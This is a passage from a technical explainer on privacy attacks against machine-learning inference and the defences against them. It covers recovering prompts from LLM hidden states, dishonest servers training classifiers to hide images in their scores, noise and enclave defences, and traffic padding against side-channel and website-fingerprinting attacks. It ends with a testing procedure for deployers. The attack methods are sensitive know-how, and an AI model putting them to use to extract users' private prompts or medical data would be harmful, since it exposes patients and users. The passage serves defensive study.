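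High token accuracy can still leave mistakes in most texts. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, recovered 94.2% of tokens from the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small older model, but only 13.7% of 32-token passages without an error. If mistakes were independent, the figure would be about the same, at 14.8% (0.942³²). Accuracy also depends on the type of text. A simpler decoder recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia passages and 100% from synthetic clinical notes, which followed fixed templates. Real patients' notes are less regular, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how well the decoder would work on them.

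### Depth and knowledge of the model

Engineers have often assumed that deeper layers are too abstract to invert. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on Llama 2, which has 32 layers, with 479 short prompts:

| Layer whose hidden states the attacker has | Token F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 48.2% |
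| 16 | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3% | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0% | 4.0% |

Dong and colleagues used a simple form of optimisation for layer 2. It failed at deeper layers because the gradients became enormous, so there they limited the search to combinations of a few thousand basis vectors for each token. An older attack had scored zero even at layer 2. Much of the apparent protection from depth therefore came from the weakness of earlier attacks. The token score was also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the search. In another test, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with an F1 score of 86.9%.

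Dong and colleagues suspect that language models are vulnerable because their layers all have the same width, whereas the layers of image classifiers usually get narrower. A rough count supports this. Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and each token's hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model contains 4,096 numbers, so a layer would have to discard almost all the information in that state to lose the token. A photograph, by contrast, contains far more detail than a classifier needs to keep.

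Hiding the model's weights helps more than adding layers. When Dong and colleagues attacked a medical model using only a copy adapted from its public parent, their best F1 score was 43%. A decoder trained on general prompts did far better on mental-health questions but failed on programming questions, which were unlike its training data. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) has a related aim. In its design, the server never receives numbers that have a direct algebraic relationship to the model's vocabulary.

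None of this hides the answer, which the server usually generates or receives back token by token. If the medical app replies, "A mole that bleeds needs a biopsy," whoever runs the server can tell what the patient asked about without inverting anything.

### Outputs that carry the input

A cautious developer might run the whole network on the phone and send the server only the classifier's scores. Malekzadeh and Gündüz, in *Vicious Classifiers*, showed that this can fail if the server's owner trained the network. The owner trains the classifier together with a decoder that tries to redraw the photograph from the scores, and rewards the classifier for helping:

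total loss = β₁ × (classification error) + β₂ × (reconstruction error)

The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the tasks. The classification usually depends only on which score is highest, so the network can use the scores' exact values to encode the picture. For example, a patient would read both 0.9137 and 0.9142 as "benign", but the decoder can reconstruct different borders from them.

| Images, and the scores sent | Accuracy of an honest network | Accuracy of a dishonest network | Similarity of the reconstruction (1 = identical) |
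|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 91.9% | 91.3% | 0.38 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 68.1% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Faces, one score per attribute | 88.4% | 88.0% | 0.81 |

For the photographs with 100 classes, the network's owner could raise the similarity between reconstructions and originals to 0.65 by giving up 3.6 points of accuracy, a loss users would hardly notice. Converting the scores to probabilities before sending them made the attack harder. When training weighted classification and reconstruction equally, it cut the similarity for those photographs from 0.47 to 0.20. Sending only the winning label would limit a two-class mole classifier to revealing one bit per photograph. Malekzadeh and Gündüz also propose testing the network on a few labelled examples, since a network trained for a hidden second task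 will probably fit its stated task less closely than an honest one.

A server can also train a model to hide information about the input in its features, which have much more room for it than the scores do. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) describes how a malicious server can do this in split training by sending the client misleading gradients until the client's layers produce features the server can already invert. In split inference, the provider usually trains the phone's layers before shipping them, so it doesn't need to mislead the client this way. Encrypting the computation doesn't prevent leaks through the scores if the server eventually sees them.

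### Noise and retrained features

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the features before sending them. Fan and Wang tested this on their smallest model, using the patients' questions. Noise with a variance of 0.1 still let the attack recover 91% of the tokens. A variance of 1 cut this to 3% but also ruined the answers. For example, the model responded to a question about horror films with remarks about a profitable investment.

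Differential privacy measures how much protection such noise provides. With parameter ε, changing the input can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1. Dong and colleagues found that a model kept most of its accuracy only at settings such as ε = 5,000, where the factor has more than 2,000 digits and is too large to provide a useful guarantee. Their decoder still worked equally well at those settings. When they instead deleted 70% or more of the numbers in each hidden state, the model's score on a standard multiple-choice test fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, but the reconstructed prompts were still more than 70% similar to the originals.

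Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, estimates which numbers help an attacker most and sets those to zero. With half the numbers set to zero, their attack recovered 36% of the tokens in patients' questions, compared with 91% when they zeroed the smallest numbers instead. They report a small loss in answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o. But in their published example at this setting, the model answered a question about why people enjoy being scared as if it were a metaphor about social divisions.

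Other defences retrain the network to produce features that are harder to invert. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trains hidden states to share as little information as possible with the prompt while remaining useful, and reports up to 35% lower attack success than existing defences. If an attacker could recover 90% of the tokens under an existing defence, a 35% reduction would still let them recover more than half.

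For images, two studies got different results for NoPeek, an established method of this kind. It greatly improved privacy in Qiu and colleagues' test, lowering the early-split score from 33.1 to 22.4 decibels. In Ren and colleagues' test, NoPeek combined with noise lowered the share of correctly labelled reconstructions only from 71.3% to 62.2%. Both results may be right, because the studies used different networks, images and settings, and one measured pixels while the other measured subjects. DISCO, which removes sensitive parts of the features, barely affected Qiu and colleagues' attack. Their comparison doesn't include how much each defence reduces accuracy, so it can't show which one is worth using.

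All these defences are limited because the server needs enough information to produce a good answer, and an attacker can use that same information. For example, a defence can hide the wallpaper behind a patient, but a mole classifier's features still have to describe the mole.

### Several servers and masked enclaves

Splitting the features among servers limits what each one receives. In *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the phone divides the features into three scrambled shares and sends each to a different company's server. Each server computes a partial result, and the phone combines them. The servers never communicate, which avoids the delays of multi-party computation. In tests on small photographs and faces, this gave about as much privacy as keeping many layers on the phone, with up to 100 times less computation on the phone and no loss of accuracy.

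Unlike the random shares in multi-party computation, each of these shares contains some information about the picture, with no proven limit on how much. An attacker with many similar images can learn to reconstruct the picture from a single share. The researchers therefore also train the network against a simulated attacker, rewarding it when the attacker's reconstructions are poor, and use a secret key to vary the scrambling between users. As in multi-party computation, the companies must not pool their shares.

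An enclave can add noise without harming the answer, because it can remove the noise afterwards. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) keeps most steps of a language model in an enclave on the main processor and sends only large matrix multiplications to an unprotected graphics card. The enclave adds random noise to the hidden state before the card multiplies it, then subtracts the noise's part of the result, which it has calculated in advance.

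A trained decoder reconstructed prompts from the card's inputs with almost 80% accuracy when there was no noise. With the noise, its reconstructions matched the prompt no better than an unrelated prompt would. The amount of noise is limited because adding and subtracting very large numbers leaves rounding errors that build up and change the model's answer.

SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as the enclave alone and up to 43% faster than Slalom, an earlier system that hides the inputs with a cipher but has to round the weights. An unprotected GPU was 10 to 27 times as fast as the enclave, so SpliTEE is probably still at least five times slower than the GPU. A GPU with its own enclave loses much less speed, so SpliTEE makes most sense for providers without one. Batan Arachchige and colleagues exclude side channels, so the operator might still recover the prompt from the tokenizer's memory addresses.

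### Choosing the split point

Ren and colleagues describe the usual way to choose a split point as balancing the phone's computation, the server's computation and the traffic between them. This method doesn't account for privacy. If the medical app's provider chooses the split, it has an incentive to put it early, where phones do the least work but the features reveal the most.

The hospital, or whoever else is responsible for the patients' data, should choose the split point instead. It should assume that whoever runs the server knows the phone's layers and the app's defence, and has many similar photographs. The provider usually built the model, although a hacker who steals stored features may know less. The hospital should also train the phone's layers itself or have someone independent examine them. It should check every update, because a provider that can replace those layers can make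 any split point unsafe.

For photographs, a late split gives some protection, though Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the phone may have to run nearly the whole network. In that case, the clinic's skin camera could run all of it and send only the label. For text, no one has shown a split point that protects a prompt from a server that knows the model and still leaves that server substantial work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that even GPT-2's last-layer states come from exactly one text, so the only difficulty is computing that text efficiently. A hospital that wouldn't send patients' questions to a company in plain text shouldn't send the company their hidden states either, unless they go to an enclave the hospital trusts.

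## Which defences hold against an attacker who retrains

Choosing the server carefully protects a patient from the server, but not from a network eavesdropper, the machine's operator or someone with a probe. Defences against these attackers add noise to what they measure, split the secret so that no single measurement depends on it, or make the measurement the same for every input.

| Channel | Add noise | Split the secret | Same observable for every input |
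|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and times | Random padding and delays | Little use, since the eavesdropper sees every packet | Equal packets at a fixed rate |
| Power and emissions | Random delays, shuffled operations | Masking | Equal current for every value, which no chip achieves exactly |
| Response time | Random delays | Little use | One response time for all inputs |
| Early exits | Weighted random exits | Little use | Whole network for every input |
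| Memory addresses | Extra random reads | Little use | Oblivious memory |
| Features sent to a server | Random noise | Shares on several servers | Homomorphic encryption |

### Why noise wears off

Suppose the medical app's server adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each token's packet. An attacker with their own account soon learns that the padding averages 15.5 bytes, with a standard deviation of 9.2. One packet then reveals little about its token. But over a 400-token answer, the average padding typically differs from 15.5 by about 0.46 bytes, so the attacker can estimate the average token length to within about half a character.

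If answers about cancer use tokens one character longer than answers about acne, one conversation separates the topics by about two standard deviations and four conversations separate them by about four, ignoring ordinary variation between answers. As with power traces, more noise only raises the number of measurements the attacker needs. That may be enough protection if the secret changes before the attacker has collected them. Masking, which splits the secret, makes noise more effective but adds little protection on a chip that produces little noise.

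A constant observable works differently. If every input x produces the trace t with the same probability, then p(t | x) = p(t), and Bayes' rule gives

p(x | t) = p(t | x) p(x) / p(t) = p(x)

If the observable has the same distribution for every input, the attacker learns nothing about the input from the traces, so collecting more traces or training a better network doesn't help. The observable can still vary randomly.

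When someone probes a stored prompt too often, *Mirage*, a defence for shared prompt caches, adds a delay drawn from the range that new prompts currently produce. Yan and Zhang point out that delaying only the first token would reveal the delay. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and the gateway holds the first one back for 0.4 seconds, about 20 tokens pile up and then arrive in a burst. *Mirage* therefore delays the whole stream by the same amount. It leaves the first few probes unprotected, on the reasoning that an attacker needs many guesses to recover a secret. It also doesn't hide the length of the answer.

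### Eleven lengths for 1,024

Suppose the app's answers are between 1 and 1,024 tokens long. The server puts each token in a packet of fixed size, sends one packet every 20 milliseconds, and adds dummy packets until the total reaches a power of two. The eavesdropper can then see only 11 lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. The length of an answer reveals at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits without padding. In the worst case, a 513-token answer grows to 1,024 packets, just under double. The patient doesn't wait for the dummy packets, because the real text arrives first.

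Padding messages to finer length steps adds fewer bytes but reveals more about their original length. Padmé, a scheme from *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018), rounds a length up so that its last few binary digits are zero, which gives smaller steps than rounding up to a power of two.

| Padding rule | Possible lengths | Most that one answer reveals | Worst-case extra traffic |
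|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 bits | None |
| Padmé | 76 | 6.2 bits | 11% |
| Next power of two | 11 | 3.5 bits | Just under 100% |
| Always 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits | 1,023 packets for a one-token answer |

The bound limits how well anyone can guess. For each of the 11 lengths, the chance that the length appears and the attacker's best guess is right can't exceed the chance p of the most likely secret. Adding up the 11 cases gives

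P(correct guess) ≤ 11p

If the patient has one of 1,000 equally likely conditions, one answer raises the attacker's chance of guessing it from 0.1% to at most 1.1%. Two answers about the same condition have 121 possible combinations of lengths, which raises the chance to at most 12.1%. With three answers there are 1,331 combinations and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. Ten answers can reveal up to 34.6 bits.

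The actual leak is usually smaller. If all 1,024 lengths were equally common, half the answers would grow to 1,024 packets, and each answer would leak about two bits on average. Traffic would rise by 33% on average.

But a small number of bits can still reveal the diagnosis. If the app writes 40 tokens about a harmless mole and 400 about a suspicious one, the padded answers have 64 and 512 packets, and anyone watching the traffic can tell them apart. Padmé would leave both lengths unchanged. *Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding* (2021) found the same weakness in a small set of files, where Padmé padded every file to a different size. The app's developers should choose the padded lengths so that answers an attacker must not distinguish have the same one. With a minimum of 512 packets, only two lengths remain, and both answers about the mole are padded to 512.

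*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that systems designed for efficiency can't reach zero leakage, so engineers should minimise the leak within a limit on extra traffic, such as 10%. A percentage limit is sensible for web pages and video, but text is so small that the limit would rule out padding the app could easily handle. Padding every answer to 1,024 packets of 200 bytes would make each one about 205 kilobytes, a tenth of the size of the photograph the patient uploaded.

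### What TLS 1.3 leaves to the application

The optional padding in TLS 1.3 can make the packets the same size. With AES-GCM, "benign" plus 58 zeros and "malignant" plus 55 zeros both become 81-byte encrypted records. Records that contain only padding can fill the slots when the model has no token ready and extend the answer to its full padded length.

The application has to decide how much to pad, when to send and when to stop, because TLS has no information about which messages should look alike, such as a reassuring answer and a worrying one. Ordinary encrypted connections therefore leak information. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020), an IETF draft on attacks of this kind, cites studies that identified Netflix videos and individual social-media clients from encrypted traffic.

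The application also has to send at a rate the model can sustain. If the model pauses during a difficult passage, dummy records fill the gap but lengthen the stream, and enough pauses could push an answer from 512 packets to 1,024. The developers can avoid most of this by sending slightly more slowly than the model generates text. They also have to pad the patient's question and apply the same protection to every connection, including the last one to the patient's phone, where Zhang and colleagues found that a supplier's padding no longer helps.

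### Testing against a model trained on the defence

Researchers have learned the most about retraining from website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper identifies the web page someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. Much of this work concerns Tor, a network that hides the destination of a connection by passing it through several relays. The attacker can download the defence's software, visit the pages with it switched on, and train on the recorded traffic.

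In the classic study *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) applied nine defences to recordings of 775 web pages loaded through an encrypted tunnel, in both the training and test sets. Earlier work had reported that padding every packet to the maximum size cut one attack's accuracy to about 7% among 1,000 pages. In the 2012 study, a different classifier trained on the padded traffic identified the right page out of 128 in 89.8% of cases.

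That padding hid the size of each packet but not the number of packets. Rounding each packet up to a power of two lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%, because it also left the number of packets visible. The 11-length scheme rounds the number of packets instead. Adding a fresh random amount of padding to each packet left accuracy at 94.9%, because the noise averages out across packets. Using a single random amount for the whole session lowered accuracy to 90.6%, with the same 7% of extra traffic.

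Dyer and colleagues also tested BuFLO, which sends packets of one size at fixed intervals for a set minimum time. With no minimum time, the classifier was still right 27.3% of the time, because longer pages took longer to send. With a ten-second minimum and a faster rate, accuracy fell to 5.1%, compared with 0.8% for guessing, but traffic grew by 419%. One setting raised accuracy from 9.9% to 27.3% for a classifier that used only total loading time, because the slow sending rate widened the time differences between pages.

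Later defences tried to avoid this cost by adding fewer dummy packets. WTF-PAD fills unusually long gaps in the traffic. According to Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019), in *Mockingbird*, it cut the accuracy of one attack from 92% to 17% when it appeared, and a deep network later reached 90% against it. Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, collected the strongest published attack on each defence:

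| Defence | Method | Strongest attack's accuracy | Limit on any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Dummy packets in long gaps | 96.6% | No |
| FRONT | Dummy packets near the start | 95.9% | No |
| Surakav | Imitation of realistic traffic by a generative network | 81.5% | No |
| RegulaTor | Smoother bursts | 67.4% | No |
| Tamaraw | Constant rates, total length rounded up | 25.3% | Yes |

A defence can look stronger than it is when tested against a weak attacker. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used only the direction of each packet to attack FRONT, a defence that adds dummy packets. Their best classifier based on hand-built statistics identified 38.5% of visits to 95 sites, while a small convolutional network trained without a graphics card identified 54.2%. When they shuffled the packets within each trace and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 7.6%.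 The network had therefore been relying on packet order, which the dummy packets only partly disguise.

Timing helps attackers even more. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) tested attacks on traffic from 95 sites protected by three defences, including FRONT and WTF-PAD. A network that read only packet directions was right 70.4% of the time, while the best attack, which counts packets in short time slots, reached 95.8%. The defences' dummy packets scrambled the directions but barely changed the packet timing.

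*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) reports that researchers still test most defences against models trained before the defence was in use, which can make a defence look much better than it is. But for language models, McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic and retrained, which is why random padding looked much less effective in their test than it probably would have against an old classifier.

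### Limits that cover every attacker

Tamaraw's limit doesn't depend on a particular attack. It sends at one constant rate in each direction and rounds the total up to a multiple of some number, so an observer sees only the rounded length ℓ. The best possible strategy is to name the site that most often has that length:

best accuracy = Σ_ℓ (share of traces with length ℓ) × (share of those from the commonest site)

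Suppose 60 of 100 traces round to 500 packets, and the most common site in that group accounts for 15 of them. The other 40 round to 600 packets, and the most common site in that group accounts for 20. An attacker does best by guessing the most common site in each group, so no attacker can be right more than 35% of the time. The app's developers could do the same calculation with diagnoses instead of sites.

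Khajavi and Wang lowered the overhead by starting every page at Tamaraw's cautious rate and switching to a lighter one after identifying which group of similar pages it belongs to. Each group has a fixed switching time, so the moment of switching reveals only the group. With small groups and fine length steps, the limit on attack accuracy was about 75%, and the defence added 136% to the traffic on average. Larger groups and coarser steps brought the limit below 17% but added 248%. None of the four strong attacks they retrained on the defended traffic exceeded the limit.

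Such tests matter even when a defence has a proof, because the proof holds only if its assumptions do. Walkie-Talkie makes pairs of sites look identical, which should limit any attacker to 50% accuracy. Rahman and colleagues report that one deep network reached 49.7%, as the theory predicts. But Khajavi and Wang list a later attack that reached 93.9%, so the traffic in that test can't have met the proof's assumptions.

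A defence also has to cover every traffic feature that varies. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that burst sizes reveal 3.02 of a possible 3.32 bits about which of ten language models wrote a reply. Burst sizes identified the model 86.9% of the time, while total volume identified it only 23.1% of the time, so padding the total would leave most of the leak. In their recordings of AI agents, the timing and order of messages still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time after they removed all size-based features, compared with 10% for guessing.

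### Statistical tests for leaking hardware

A chip's current is much harder to hold constant than a stream of packets, so evaluators look for leaks that remain. In the usual method, test vector leakage assessment, they record n traces with one fixed input and n with random inputs, alternating between the two so that slow drift affects both equally. At each moment they calculate

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

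where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. A t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Without a leak, chance alone would produce such a value at a given moment about seven times in a million. But traces are long, and over 108,300 moments chance would produce 0.7 crossings on average.

The t-test compares only averages. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a masked bit at the same moment and draws one unit of power for each 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal and the chip draws either 0 or 2 units. If the secret is 1, the shares differ and the chip always draws 1 unit. The average is 1 in both cases, so the t-test detects no difference, even though the two distributions don't overlap.

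Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. They set its threshold at 11.18 to match the false-alarm rate of the t-test's threshold of 4.5. They tried both tests on a microcontroller that computed one neuron of a digit classifier and shuffled its 784 multiplications as a defence. With 25,000 traces in each group, the t-test statistic stayed near its threshold, while the Anderson–Darling statistic clearly exceeded its threshold from about 20,000 traces onwards.

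Mikulec and colleagues then used the two moments that the new test rated highest to recover one byte of a secret weight, with up to 50,000 traces. They didn't recover it using the moments that the t-test picked, which suggests that the new test had found a real leak. Their assumption that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5 made the attack easier, because it left only 14 possible values for that byte.

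Passing a test shows only that it found no leak with those inputs and that number of traces. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, a leak with t = 3 after 10,000 traces will probably reach 4.5 after 22,500. Both tests also analyse each moment separately, so they miss masked secrets whose shares leak at different moments unless the evaluator combines the measurements.

Mikulec and colleagues describe an alternative in which a neural network learns to tell the two groups of traces apart. Much like a real attacker who retrains, it can combine information from distant moments in a trace and cope with misaligned traces. But it needs more data, and if it fails, the cause may just be poor training.

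### A procedure for deployers

1. List the observers for each connection and each machine. For the medical app, these include the café's network, the operator of each server, other customers of the same model, anyone who can get near the patient's phone, and the servers that decrypt the data.
2. For each observer, list what varies with the input. The developers can submit photographs of harmless and suspicious moles in random order, record everything that observer could measure, and train a new classifier to tell the two apart. They should include total length, timing and the size of the request, even if they have already padded the packets.
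3. Fix each item on the list, or bound it. Where a constant is affordable, use one. Where it isn't, allow a few values, make sure that sensitive alternatives share a value, and calculate how much the observer could learn over all of a patient's conversations. Where only noise or masking is possible, limit the number of measurements, for example by changing a device's key well before an attacker could collect enough traces. Then train the classifier again on the protected system, and repeat the test whenever the model, the serving software or the hardware changes.
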